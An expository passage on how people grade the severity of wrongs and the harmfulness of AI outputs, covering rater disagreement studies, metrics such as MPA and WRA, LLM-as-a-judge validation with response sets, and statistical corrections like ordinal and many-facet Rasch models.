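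*Reluctance to Downplay* proposes that calling one wrong less bad than another can look like excusing it. The asymmetry was larger when a judgement reflected on someone's moral character and when the wrongs seemed especially important to condemn, which supports this explanation. Observers' judgements of other people's characters followed a similar pattern, so people may have a social reason to avoid calling a wrong less bad. Ranking two good deeds doesn't excuse anyone, so a similar reluctance might help explain why Tan, Anderson and Basu, in *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, found that the same difference in magnitude affected judgements of good acts more than judgements of bad ones.

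These results are a reason not to use a very severe reference item. If a murder is scored 100, raters must judge almost everything downward from it, and they may give an assault and a threat similar scores to avoid seeming to excuse either. If a minor theft is scored 10, they judge upward and should separate the assault from the threat more clearly. The National Survey of Crime Severity used a mild reference item, the theft of a bicycle from the street. But no experiment described here varied the reference item in this way, and a number supplied by a researcher may affect people less than a punishment they have just chosen themselves.

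A mild reference item also has drawbacks. Raters have to give murder a very high number, so small differences in how they use ratios become large differences in scores. The wider gaps may not be more accurate, because someone who has just condemned a minor offence may exaggerate the next one to show that they know it is worse. For ranking harms, a fairly mild reference item still seems better because missing a real difference is the more obvious error. A researcher who wants to report the size of the differences would be safer repeating the study with a more severe reference item to see whether the ratios change.

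Item order needs similar care. Kern and Bales (1980), in *Measuring the Severity of Self-Reported Delinquency*, gave 172 student raters lists of offences in different orders. This stops any one offence from always following a murder, but raters still compress their ratings of milder offences that come after severe ones. Starting everyone with mild practice items might reduce the problem. If the effect depends on raters' fear of seeming callous, it might also help to keep ratings anonymous and ask about the damage done instead of the punishment deserved.

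### Severity as a mental magnitude

People seem to compare wrongs much as they compare sizes or weights. In *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude* (2017), one group established the relative severity of 20 violations. A second group then chose the more severe violation in all 190 possible pairs, and the researchers measured how quickly they chose.

The response times showed two patterns that also occur when people compare physical quantities. One is the distance effect: people choose faster when the items are further apart. Murder and lying, for example, should be easier to compare than two kinds of theft. The other is the semantic congruity effect: people answer faster when the wording of the question matches the items' end of the scale. "Which is more severe?" fits two grave wrongs better than two trivial ones, just as "Which is larger?" fits two elephants better than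 two mice.

This is evidence that people have a graded sense of severity and don't just sort acts into right and wrong. But it doesn't show that the grades have meaningful ratios. People also show a distance effect when they decide which of two letters comes later in the alphabet, and nobody thinks one letter is twice as late as another. The response times also don't determine the severity values, because a researcher could square every value and describe the same times with a different formula.

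People's choices also suggest that they can rank harms by severity. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tests whether moral preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who finds A worse than B, and B worse than C, also finds A worse than C. The choices of all 28 people fitted a single consistent order with some random errors. A model that allowed only smaller errors fitted poorly, so the choices were noisy.

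That order may still change with the task, even when a person is consistent within each one. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) argues that people at least sometimes construct moral judgements on the spot, in response to the context and the question. In the drunk-driving experiment, for example, asking which driver deserved less punishment instead of more changed how many people treated the cases as equal.

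Theft would allow a stricter test of ratios because a rater can adjust the amount stolen, much as a listener adjusts the volume of a tone. The rater could name the amounts that make a theft two, three or six times as bad as stealing $100, and a researcher could check the answers for commutativity and multiplicativity, as psychologists did for loudness. Assaults and humiliations have no amount to adjust, so a researcher could not use this test to check whether a rater who calls an assault twice as bad as a theft means the same thing by "twice" as when comparing two thefts.

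## What goes wrong when people grade the safety of AI outputs?

An AI output has usually harmed nobody by the time a rater sees it, so the rater has to imagine who might come across it, how likely it is to hurt them and how badly. People who rate the seriousness of crimes, by contrast, usually know who the victim was and what happened to them. A chatbot's mistake about mixing cleaning products could kill someone, though few people would act on it, while an insulting stereotype could mildly offend thousands. Anyone who grades both from 0 to 4 has to weigh likelihood against severity, and two careful raters may weigh them differently.

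*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) describes a picture that an image generator made from the request "stubbed toe nothing gory". Thirty-five people rated it from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). One person gave it 0, four gave 1, fourteen gave 2, ten gave 3 and six gave 4. The women's average was 2.8 and the men's was 2.1. Some raters may have felt disgusted, while others may have been thinking of children or marking the generator down for ignoring the words "nothing gory", but we can't tell from the scores alone.

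*Farsight* (2024), which describes a tool that helps developers foresee the harms their AI applications might cause, gave early evidence that people disagree about how severe those harms are. Ratings of severity had a weighted kappa of only 0.09. The raters hardly agreed more than they would have by chance, even though weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. However, a low kappa doesn't show why people disagree.

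### Written rules and personal views

Companies collect safety ratings in two ways. Trained raters apply a written policy, even when they disagree with it. Crowd raters, usually members of the public recruited online, report their own view.

If two trained raters disagree about an image, one of them has misread the image or the policy, or the policy doesn't settle the case. Two crowd raters can disagree even when both report their views accurately. Trained raters can also agree and be wrong, because they will all miss a type of harm that their policy overlooks.

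In practice, raters find it hard to keep the two approaches apart, especially when they have only just read the policy. They may apply the parts they remember and fill the gaps with their own values. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues studied 5,372 comments that crowd raters left while rating generated images. The instructions encouraged neutrality, and the researchers' classifier detected no moral language in them, but it detected moral reasoning in about a quarter of the comments.

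### Two properties of a useful harm scale

Mishra and colleagues wanted to know whether people's scores on a 0 to 4 scale follow harm severity. Nobody can observe severity directly, so they compared each rater's scores with a standard that labels every item safe or unsafe. The labels come either from trained raters or from the rest of the crowd. They then looked for two properties:

- Higher scores should mark worse items. Among the images that a rater scores 3, a larger share should be unsafe than among those the rater scores 2.
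- Scores should separate unsafe items from safe ones. Unsafe images should tend to get higher scores than safe images.

To measure the first property, let Precision(s) be the share of the images with score s that are unsafe according to the standard. For each score, the calculation adds up how far its precision rises above the precision of the lower scores:

Y(s) = Σ [Precision(s) − highest Precision(j) for any j ≤ i], summed over every i below s

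The calculation skips scores the rater never uses. Monotonic precision area (MPA) is the sum of all Y(s) divided by the largest possible total, which is 6 on a five-point scale. Negative results count as 0.

The measure of the second property is weighted recall area (WRA):

WRA = Σ P(score below s, if the item is safe) × P(score of s, if the item is unsafe)

WRA is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item has a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties count as failures, so a rater who picked among the five scores at random would have a WRA of 0.4, not 0.5. Mishra and colleagues combine MPA and WRA with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

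In this invented example, three people rate 12 images, and all the trained raters agree that six images are safe and six are unsafe.

| Rater | Scores for safe images | Scores for unsafe images | MPA | WRA | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only 0 and 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Uses the whole scale | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
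| Stays near the middle | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The first rater makes no mistakes, so WRA is 1. But this rater uses only two scores, which allows one comparison, between a precision of 1 at score 4 and a precision of 0 at score 0. That is one out of a possible six, so MPA is 1/6. The second rater's precision is higher at each of scores 2, 3 and 4 than at scores 0 and 1, which gives six comparisons and an MPA of 1.

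The third rater gave 10 of the 12 images the same score, yet has a higher MPA than the first rater and a slightly higher harmonic mean. MPA therefore depends on how many different scores a rater uses as well as on what the rater can see. Many raters prefer extreme scores, and this response style can make a flawless rater look unresponsive.

The second rater could also have chosen between 2, 3 and 4 at random and still got a perfect MPA of 1, because the standard only had two labels, safe and unsafe. MPA reflects finer distinctions only when the standard is itself graded. In simulations by Mishra and colleagues, the trained raters varied in strictness, so the worst items received more "unsafe" labels than the borderline ones. MPA then fell sharply for raters who gave random scores above 0 to all the severe items, while WRA and ordinary rank correlations barely changed. The main argument for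 using MPA is that it can detect a fault that the usual measures miss.

### How the standard changes the result

The first dataset contains about 1,000 generated images. More than 600 people in 30 groups, defined by age, gender and ethnicity, rated the images for harm, and five trained raters labelled each image safe or unsafe. The second dataset contains 107,620 online comments that people rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Mishra and colleagues grouped those raters by age, sexuality and how important religion was to them. This dataset had no trained raters, so they used the rest of the crowd as the standard.

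| Items | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Trained raters | Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to other groups' |
| Images | Rest of the crowd | Black groups had the lowest MPA and the lowest WRA |
| Comments | Rest of the crowd | Groups for whom religion was important had lower MPA, as did LGBTQ+ groups; groups aged 18 to 24 had the highest harmonic means |

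The Black raters' position changed although their image ratings stayed the same. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the trained raters' policy covered harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgement did. They didn't test this explanation, but the result shows that a low value measures distance from a particular standard.

One image in the first dataset came from a prompt that involved a racial slur against Black people. Wang and colleagues report that every Black rater called the image safe and every other rater called it unsafe. Compared with the other raters, the Black raters would seem to have missed a harm, but they may have understood the context better than anyone else.

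Looking at types of harm separately also changes the picture. This table gives each ethnic group's MPA against the trained raters.

| Raters | Sexual images | Violent images | Images showing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Latinx raters had the lowest values for sexual images but the second highest for violent ones, and they were close to the top for bias. Their low overall values probably come mostly from the sexual images. Values also differ much more between topics than between ethnic groups.

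Mishra and colleagues say the values for bias are low because bias is harder to judge objectively. Another possible cause is that the trained raters called many of these images safe. When few images are unsafe, precision is low at every score and has little room to rise. WRA doesn't depend on the share of unsafe images, and it was about as high for bias (0.48 to 0.54) as for violence (0.50 to 0.55). It was clearly higher for sexual images (0.62 to 0.66), so raters seem to have agreed more with the policy about those.

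Rater strictness can also lower MPA. An earlier analysis of the comments found that religious raters tended to give higher toxicity scores. Suppose the rest of the crowd agrees about every comment, and a religious group ranks the comments in the same order but scores each one a point higher, up to the maximum of 4. If we average MPA over the crowd's four possible cut-offs for "unsafe", as Mishra and colleagues did, a group that copied the crowd exactly would get 0.83. The religious group would get at most 0.54, even though it sees the same differences between comments.

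A low value is therefore a reason to examine a group's ratings rather than drop the group. Mishra and colleagues agree, and advise researchers to check which scores the raters used and to read the items where the pattern breaks down. They also suggest choosing the most responsive raters from every group. That keeps the groups represented, but it could still remove the members who disagree most with the standard.

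### Trained raters and the public

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) describes how the image ratings were collected. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find harmless-sounding prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Each person rated about 50 images, and about 32 people rated each image.

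In one study, 25 percent of the images were reportedly called safe by most of the trained raters but rated unsafe by the public. This was most common for stereotypes and other forms of bias. If the public is the standard, the trained raters also made the opposite error for violence, calling some images unsafe that the public considered safe.

Rastogi and colleagues deliberately included more images that had divided the trained raters, so the 25 percent doesn't estimate how often policies miss harms in general. All five raters had agreed on 78 percent of the images in the original contest, but on only 42 percent of those in the study. The researchers also asked each person one question about harm to themselves and one about harm to others, then used the higher answer, which makes the public look more cautious than either question alone would.

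In an earlier dataset of chatbot conversations, trained raters were more likely than the public to call an item unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that images are more open to interpretation than text. But the two datasets contain different material, so comparing them isn't evidence about how ratings of images and text differ.

Differences between groups of the public were reliable but fairly small. A randomly chosen woman's rating had a probability of about 0.55 of being higher than a randomly chosen man's, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability that a Black rater's score was higher than a White rater's was 0.57. White raters gave scores of 3 or 4 least often, and when they did, the trained raters usually agreed. Rastogi and colleagues think White raters may be better at judging severity. But anyone who gives high scores only in the clearest cases will agree with the trained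 raters more often on those cases, even without better judgement.

### Harm to whom, and harm from what?

Most safety ratings record only how harmful an output is. Wang and colleagues used the same image ratings to compare people's answers about themselves with their answers about others.

| Raters | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
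| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Every group thought the images would harm others more than themselves. Average ratings also varied less across ethnic groups for harm to others, with a range of 0.20 points compared with 0.39 for harm to themselves. A study that asked only about harm to others would therefore find about half as much difference between ethnic groups.

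Comparing the two answers also helps to separate what raters perceive from how they use the scale. A habit of giving high numbers should raise scores on both questions. Black raters' scores were 0.39 points above White raters' on the first question but only 0.19 above on the second, so a constant difference in strictness can't explain all of the first gap.

Wang and colleagues tested whether people were reacting to pictures of their own group. Removing 350 sexual or gender-related images hardly changed the difference between women's and men's ratings, and removing 200 images about race or nationality had little effect on the difference between White and other raters. Seeing one's own group in the picture doesn't seem to be the main cause of these differences. Raters may also have had different "others" in mind, because the question didn't say whether it meant the general public, children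 or the group in the picture.

It is unclear whether people agree more when they rate harm to themselves or harm to others. Wang and colleagues write that people rated harm to themselves more consistently, but the agreement scores they print are 0.568 for harm to oneself and 0.658 for harm to others, which would mean the opposite.

The comments show that raters were also confused about what they were judging. The instructions were to concentrate on the image, but many raters also judged the prompt. One wrote that the image wasn't harmful but the prompt "definitely is". Some marked an image as harmful because it didn't match the prompt. Others seemed to let nudity outweigh everything else in the image, including stereotypes and violence.

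Technical flaws in the images also changed some people's judgements. Image generators of the time often distorted faces and limbs. One rater dismissed a distorted face as harmless, while another took a similar distortion as a sign of pain. In one picture, viewers could easily mistake red paint for blood. Wang and colleagues recommend asking about image quality separately, although they doubt that people can fully separate it from safety.

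A more direct test would be to show one group the flawed image and another group a repaired version. If the repaired image received a lower harm score, the difference would show how much the flaw had added to the score. Researchers need to know this before comparing safety scores over time, because a newer image generator could score better just by drawing hands correctly.

The comments can't show how common each confusion was, because people commented on only 17 percent of the images they rated, and a third of the raters never commented. The figures on moral reasoning also depend on GPT-4o's classifications, many of which were wrong when Wang and colleagues tested them. In that test, only 31 percent of the texts it labelled as being about purity were about purity.

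### Items with more than one defensible rating

Even a clearly worded question can have more than one reasonable answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes. A task is ambiguous if it leaves out context a rater needs, such as what the speaker meant, and adding that context solves the problem. A task is vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype", in which case the concept needs a better definition.

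*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers ignore such cases. Evaluators usually check a language model that acts as a judge by comparing its answers with the majority answer from people, which they treat as correct.

Most rating tasks use forced choice, where people must pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues instead propose response sets, where people select every option they consider reasonable. A rater asked whether a comment is toxic can then answer "yes", "no" or both. Adding a "maybe" option has the same effect, as long as raters always use it when both answers seem reasonable.

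Suppose that 30 percent of people think a comment is clearly toxic, 30 percent think it clearly isn't, and 40 percent think that either answer is reasonable. If a fifth of the undecided group choose "yes" when forced to pick, the share of "yes" answers is

0.30 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.38

But the share of people who accept "yes" as a reasonable answer is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. A company that removes comments when at least half of people accept "toxic" as a reasonable label would remove this one if it used response sets but keep it if it used forced choice.

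Guerdan and colleagues write the general relation as

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of people who would give each response set after careful thought. E adds mistakes, such as lapses of attention, and F describes how people choose when several options seem reasonable. O is the share of people who pick each option in a forced-choice survey. Even if nobody makes mistakes, researchers can't recover θ from O when the survey lacks a single option for some response sets. The same 38 percent could come from a public in which 38 percent are certain the comment is toxic and the rest are certain it isn't.

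Forcing raters to choose one answer can also make a worse automated judge look better. Suppose 60 of 100 comments have one defensible answer and the other 40 have two, and most people choose "no" for those 40.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear comments | 60 | 45 |
| Answer on the other 40 | Always yes | Always no |
| Matches the majority's choice | 60% | 85% |
| Gives a defensible answer | 100% | 85% |

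Judge B agrees with the majority more often than Judge A does, although it makes 15 clear mistakes and Judge A makes none. Judge B scores higher only because, like people, it tends to answer "no" when either answer is defensible.

In simulations, this effect influenced the choice of judge more than people's mistakes did. Those mistakes made every judge look worse but usually didn't change the judges' order. The simulations also showed that better questions can save money. One rating per item with a "maybe" option led to judges as good as three ratings per item without it.

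Guerdan and colleagues then compared five commercial language models on real toxicity ratings. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" in one category and didn't show how many of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several assumptions. If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge, matching people's decisions to remove or keep a comment 61 percent of the time. If 40 percent would have, Sonnet matched them 42 percent of the time and Mistral Small 100 percent. Ranking the models by majority agreement put Sonnet first in both cases.

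Mistral Small's figure was only 6 percent under the first assumption. We would expect a rise from 6 to 100 percent from any model that calls nearly every comment toxic, so the rise is hardly evidence that Mistral Small is a good judge. It shows how much the result depends on a quantity that the survey didn't measure. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the later version of the work, covers 11 rating tasks and nine language models, and reports that forced choice can select a judge that performs up to 31 percent worse than the one selected with response sets.

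### Graded and plural harm labels

In 2026, *PluriHarms* replaced the usual labels of "harmful" and "harmless" with a distribution of scores. One hundred people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The examples marking the ends of the scale were a question about the weather in Seattle at the bottom and one about trafficking children at the top. The researchers chose mostly borderline requests because existing datasets contain too many obvious cases. People rated requests instead of answers so that the results wouldn't depend on any one model.

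Keeping every score, rather than only the average, shows where people disagree. Disagreement was greatest for requests of medium to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. The scale produces part of this pattern, because an average can be close to 0 or 100 only if nearly everyone gives a score near that end of the scale.

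The content of the requests explained about 27 percent of the variation in scores, while the raters' own traits explained only 2 percent, or 7 percent when the analysis allowed traits to act in combination. People gave higher scores to immediate, tangible dangers, such as harm to children, than to psychological or social harms. Raters who had experienced more abuse online gave higher scores, while men, more educated people and liberals gave lower ones. A rater's demographic group is therefore a poor predictor of how that person will rate a particular request, so a company can't represent the range of opinion just by recruiting a few people from each group.

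*PluriHarms* found that AI safety models predicted people's scores better when they adapted to each person. The paper presents this as progress towards systems that respect different values, but part of the improvement may come from learning how high each rater usually scores. A model that learned only that one rater usually gives 70s and another usually gives 40s would also make better predictions. A fairer test would first subtract each rater's average, then check whether the model can still predict which requests that person finds unusually harmful.

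### Telling the failures apart

Safety ratings can go wrong in at least four ways, and each leaves different traces in the data.

| Failure | What happens | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | Raters answer different questions, for example about the prompt and about the image | Agreement rises when the question names the object, the people at risk and the kind of harm |
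| Missing standard | Raters don't know where harm begins or how to weigh it | Raters change their own scores when they see an item again weeks later, or accept several scores as reasonable |
| Scale use | Raters see the same differences but report them with different numbers | Raters make the same choices between pairs, while their scores differ by a steady shift or stretch |
| Real disagreement | Raters understand the question and hold different views | Raters repeat their own choices, and people who share a view agree with each other more than with the rest |

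Rastogi and colleagues used the image ratings to compare how well each group's members agreed with one another and with outsiders. Black raters had an agreement score of 0.26 among themselves and 0.23 with others. For Black raters aged 18 to 27, the figures were 0.33 and 0.24. Carelessness would lower both figures, so the difference suggests a shared view. That could explain why Black groups looked unresponsive when their ratings were compared with the rest of the crowd's.

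East Asian and Latinx raters had the lowest MPA against the trained raters, but members of each group agreed with each other no more than with outsiders. Those aged 44 and over agreed with each other slightly less than with outsiders. A distinctive group view is therefore unlikely to explain their low MPA. Two other explanations fit better. Members of each group may have used the scale differently from one another, or they may have lacked a settled standard. The data can't separate these explanations because no one asked the raters to judge the same images twice or to choose between pairs.

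A new study could collect the missing evidence without many more raters. Suppose 200 people rate 60 chatbot answers. Half the raters see only the question "How harmful is this?", and the other half see a version that names the likely reader and asks about likelihood and severity separately. Everyone also rates the same five reference items, chooses the more harmful answer in 20 pairs, and repeats ten ratings two weeks later. The reference items matter because people who see different answers may be judging them against different things, as happened with the prank and the war crime.

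If raters who answer separate questions agree more than raters who answer the original question, the original was probably unclear, though separate questions may also have made the judgement easier. If people contradict their own earlier ratings, they lack a stable standard, and a written policy with examples might help. The policy could also make people's ratings agree without changing anyone's view of the harm, so the researcher should ask for personal views separately.

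Differences in strictness are the hardest to interpret. Two raters may put ten answers in the same order, but one scores them from 0 to 2 and the other from 2 to 4. If they were rating speech quality, a researcher could reasonably treat this gap as bias in how they use the scale, but when they are rating safety, the second rater may believe that more of the answers are dangerous. Pairwise choices can't show which explanation is right, and Rasch models, which estimate each rater's strictness, would remove the gap whether it came from bias or from a real difference in belief.

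Asking two raters whether the chatbot should have given each answer, as well as asking for a score, can show whether they disagree about safety or only use the scale differently. If both would block the same three answers, they agree about safety even though their scores differ. If one would block two and the other seven, they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and subtracting each rater's average score would erase that disagreement.

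## Can statistical models correct for the way raters use a scale?

Subtracting each rater's average makes the scores fairer if raters differ only in their scoring habits, but it can also erase a real disagreement about risk. Corrections make different assumptions about the raters and about who rated which items.

| Correction | What it removes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting each rater's mean | A constant shift | Every rater saw items of the same average quality |
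| Standardising each rater's scores | A shift and a stretch | The items also varied equally in quality for every rater |
| Linear correction towards other raters' scores | A shift and a stretch | The other raters are right on average |
| Ordinal regression with rater effects | A shift, without assuming equal steps | Impressions vary in a known pattern, such as a bell curve |
| Many-facet Rasch model | A shift, without assuming equal steps, while allowing for difficult items | A rater is equally strict on every item, and shared items connect the raters |

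### Shifting and stretching the scores

Some studies need no correction, such as *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on creative teamwork with and without AI in which the same four people scored every team's proposals. Rater A had the lowest average score, 3.05, while rater D averaged 5.36. The paper's "severity" estimates run from −1.37 for A, the strictest rater, to 0.94 for D, so lower values mean stricter scoring.

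Rater A's strictness lowered every team's average by the same amount, so it didn't affect the ranking. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero because it counts the gaps between raters' averages as disagreement. Those gaps don't affect correlations, and the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. Subtracting each rater's mean would have raised alpha without changing the ranking.

Differences in strictness matter more when raters judge different items. Subtracting each rater's average can then distort the scores, as it can with magnitude estimates, and standardising can distort them further. In this invented example, two raters have identical habits and report their impressions exactly, but rater 1 happens to receive three good answers and rater 2 receives three worse ones.

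| Answer | Rater | Raw score | Minus the rater's mean | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70 | −10 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 10 | −20 | −1 |
| E | 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |

Standardising means subtracting the rater's mean from each score and then dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's scores, which is 10 for rater 1 and 20 for rater 2. The raw scores were correct. Subtracting the mean alone puts F first, although F is 40 points worse than C. Standardising gives F the same score as C, and D the same score as A, although D is 60 points worse than A.

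Assigning items at random reduces this error if each rater judges enough of them. If answer quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average quality of a random set of four answers has a standard error of 10 points. For a set of 100, the standard error is 2 points.

Standardising also amplifies the noise from careless raters, even when everyone judges the same items. If a rater scores every answer at random between 49 and 51, standardising spreads those scores as widely as a careful rater's.

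Akrami and Gamper avoided the problem of different items by comparing each rater of speech clips with other people who had rated the same clips. Besides subtracting the average gap, they tried a linear correction:

corrected rating = a × rating + b

They chose a and b for each rater to bring the corrected ratings as close as possible to the other raters' averages. If the others gave three clips averages of 2, 3 and 4, and a rater who favours the extremes gave them 1, 3 and 5, then multiplying that rater's scores by a = 0.5 and adding b = 1.5 makes them match the averages.

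They then tested how well a program's predictions agreed with corrected and uncorrected ratings.

| Correction to the test ratings | Correlation with predictions | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.586 |
| Subtracting the average gap | 0.800 | 0.535 |
| Linear correction | 0.798 | 0.392 |

The linear correction reduced the error most but gave no better correlation than subtracting the gap. Part of the reduction is probably an artefact of random errors in the ratings, which tend to push the best-fitting value of a below 1 even for a rater with no unusual habits. A value below 1 pulls the corrected ratings closer together, and a program makes smaller errors when it predicts numbers that vary less.

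Akrami and Gamper call their results preliminary. They corrected the ratings of anyone who had rated at least five clips, but five ratings are few for estimating two constants. The method also treats the other raters as the standard, so a rater will look strict if the others who rated the same clips were mostly lenient. Repeating the calculation with corrected ratings might help, but they left that for later work.

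### Unequal steps between categories

A linear correction can't fix unequal steps on a scale, because it shifts and rescales all the categories together. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Liddell and Kruschke looked at articles that mentioned "Likert" in three leading psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data (68, according to *Ordinal Models*) used a metric model, which treats the categories as equally spaced numbers.

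Liddell and Kruschke showed that treating ordinal ratings as evenly spaced numbers can produce false alarms, miss real effects and even reverse the order of two averages. They recommend ordinal models, which estimate the cut points between categories from the data.

An invented example shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose that impressions of two chatbots follow bell curves and every rater has cut points at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Impressions can go above 5, but the highest score is 5.

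| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average impression | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation of impressions | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of 5s | 57% | 50% |
| Share of 1s | 12% | 0.1% |
| Average score | 3.93 | 4.32 |

Chatbot A makes the better impression on average but gets the lower average score, because the scale has no scores high enough for its best impressions. An ordinal model that allows a different spread for each chatbot can recover the right order from these ratings.

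The recovery depends on the assumption that impressions follow bell curves, though. A has more 5s and also more 1s, so the distributions cross, as they did when relabelling a category reversed two means. The ratings don't show how far above 4.5 the best impressions were, so the model infers this from the assumed shape of the curve. This replaces the assumption of equal steps with one about how unobserved impressions are distributed. If the two analyses disagree, a researcher should report both and show the full distributions.

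Adding rater effects to an ordinal model lets the cut points differ between raters. A strict rater's cut points are all shifted up by the same amount. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale has outer cut points further apart. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting ordinal models with free software.

Giving every rater separate cut points requires many ratings per person, and even then some cut points can't be estimated. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models that judge the same outputs on a five-point scale, one using every score and the other only 3, 4 and 5. These ratings can't be used to estimate how bad an output must be to get a 2 from the second model, because that model never gave one.

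### What an average assumes about preferences

People usually average ratings to find out which system raters prefer. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) use economic theory to work out when this is justified. They treat a system as a lottery whose outputs vary in value to the rater, and each rating as an estimate of that value. Under this model, the average shows which system raters prefer only if several conditions hold.

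One condition is that the ratings preserve differences in value. Equal steps between ratings don't guarantee this. Suppose a rater's impressions run from 0 to 5 and the rater always rounds up to a whole number. System X's outputs are all worth 2.9, so its average rating is 3. Half of system Y's outputs are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1, so its ratings are 3 and 4 and average 3.5. Y gets the higher average rating, even though X's outputs are worth more on average (2.9 against 2.6).

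Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding can cause such a reversal only if the true difference is less than one point. They note that differences this small are common because new systems are often only slightly better than old ones. The example is extreme, however, because rounding usually adds about the same amount to each average when both systems produce outputs across the whole scale.

Raters must also prefer the system whose outputs have the higher average value. This condition fails if a few terrible outputs make a system unusable. A chatbot that insults one customer in a thousand could have a higher average than a duller one, but a company might still refuse to use it. Adjusting for raters' strictness won't fix this, because the ratings of the individual outputs may all be accurate.

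When several people rate, they must also agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same numbers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest showing raters an example of each. They think this can work for translation but not for story writing, where excellent outputs can differ greatly. They also argue that standardising scores is no general solution, partly because the scores may not follow a normal distribution. This objection seems weak, because standardising removes a simple shift and stretch from any distribution if the raters judged the same items. Their stronger objection is that standardising can't correct unequal steps between points on the scale.

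The researchers tested the usual method, averaging five-point ratings, on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The averages supported only two of the five preferences they expected, and put the largest model's stories above the human ones. The researchers then asked raters to read stories from two sources and estimate how likely they were to prefer one source over the other, which produced all five expected preferences. But the researchers had assumed that larger models write better stories, so matching their expectations doesn't show that the second method is correct.

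### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in educational testing in 1989, estimates the quality of each system, the difficulty of each item and the strictness of each rater together. It describes the choice between neighbouring scores:

odds of score k over k − 1 = exp(θ − δ − α − τₖ)

Here θ is the system's quality, δ is the item's difficulty, α is the rater's strictness and τₖ is the threshold for moving up to score k. For chatbots, an item could be a prompt, and a hard prompt lowers every chatbot's chance of a high score.

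If the terms other than α add up to 0.5, a rater with α = 0 has odds of exp(0.5) = 1.65 in favour of the higher of two scores, and a stricter rater with α = 1 has odds of exp(−0.5) = 0.61. If the score was one of these two, the probability that it was the higher one is 62 percent for the first rater and 38 percent for the stricter rater.

Strictness therefore affects scores less near the ends of the scale. The table shows the average score the model predicts on a five-point scale with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

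| Quality minus difficulty | Rater with α = 0 | Rater with α = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fairly good) | 3.87 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 4 (excellent) | 4.92 | 4.79 | 0.13 |

Both raters give the excellent output nearly full marks, so a correction that added the same number of points to all of the strict rater's scores would raise the excellent output's score too much or the fairly good output's score too little.

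The model often makes no difference to a ranking. If every rater scores every system on every item, its estimates of θ put the systems in the same order as their total scores. In the relabelling example, the system with two 3s would stay ahead of the one with a 1 and a 4 even if the top label changed from 4 to 7, because the model uses the number of steps passed rather than their labels. But each step still has equal weight in the total, even though the model estimates the thresholds separately. The model helps mainly when raters judge different items or when the researcher wants to examine the raters themselves.

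*Rating the Raters* explains that Rasch researchers treat a poor fit as a sign of a problem with the raters, the items or the concept, instead of changing the model until it fits. Other researchers prefer to relax the model's assumptions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) does this for two assumptions in common versions, that a rater is equally strict with everyone and stays equally strict throughout a session. A tired rater may become stricter after 200 answers, for example, but estimating that change requires more data than estimating one value of α.

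### Why raters need shared items

Suppose rater 1 judges answers A and B, while rater 2 judges answers C and D and gives lower scores. Either C and D are worse or rater 2 is stricter, but we can't determine which from the ratings. If we add 1 to both the quality of C and D and the strictness of rater 2, θ − α in the formula stays the same, and so does the probability of every score.

One shared answer is enough to connect the raters. In this example, a simple shift in points stands in for the Rasch model:

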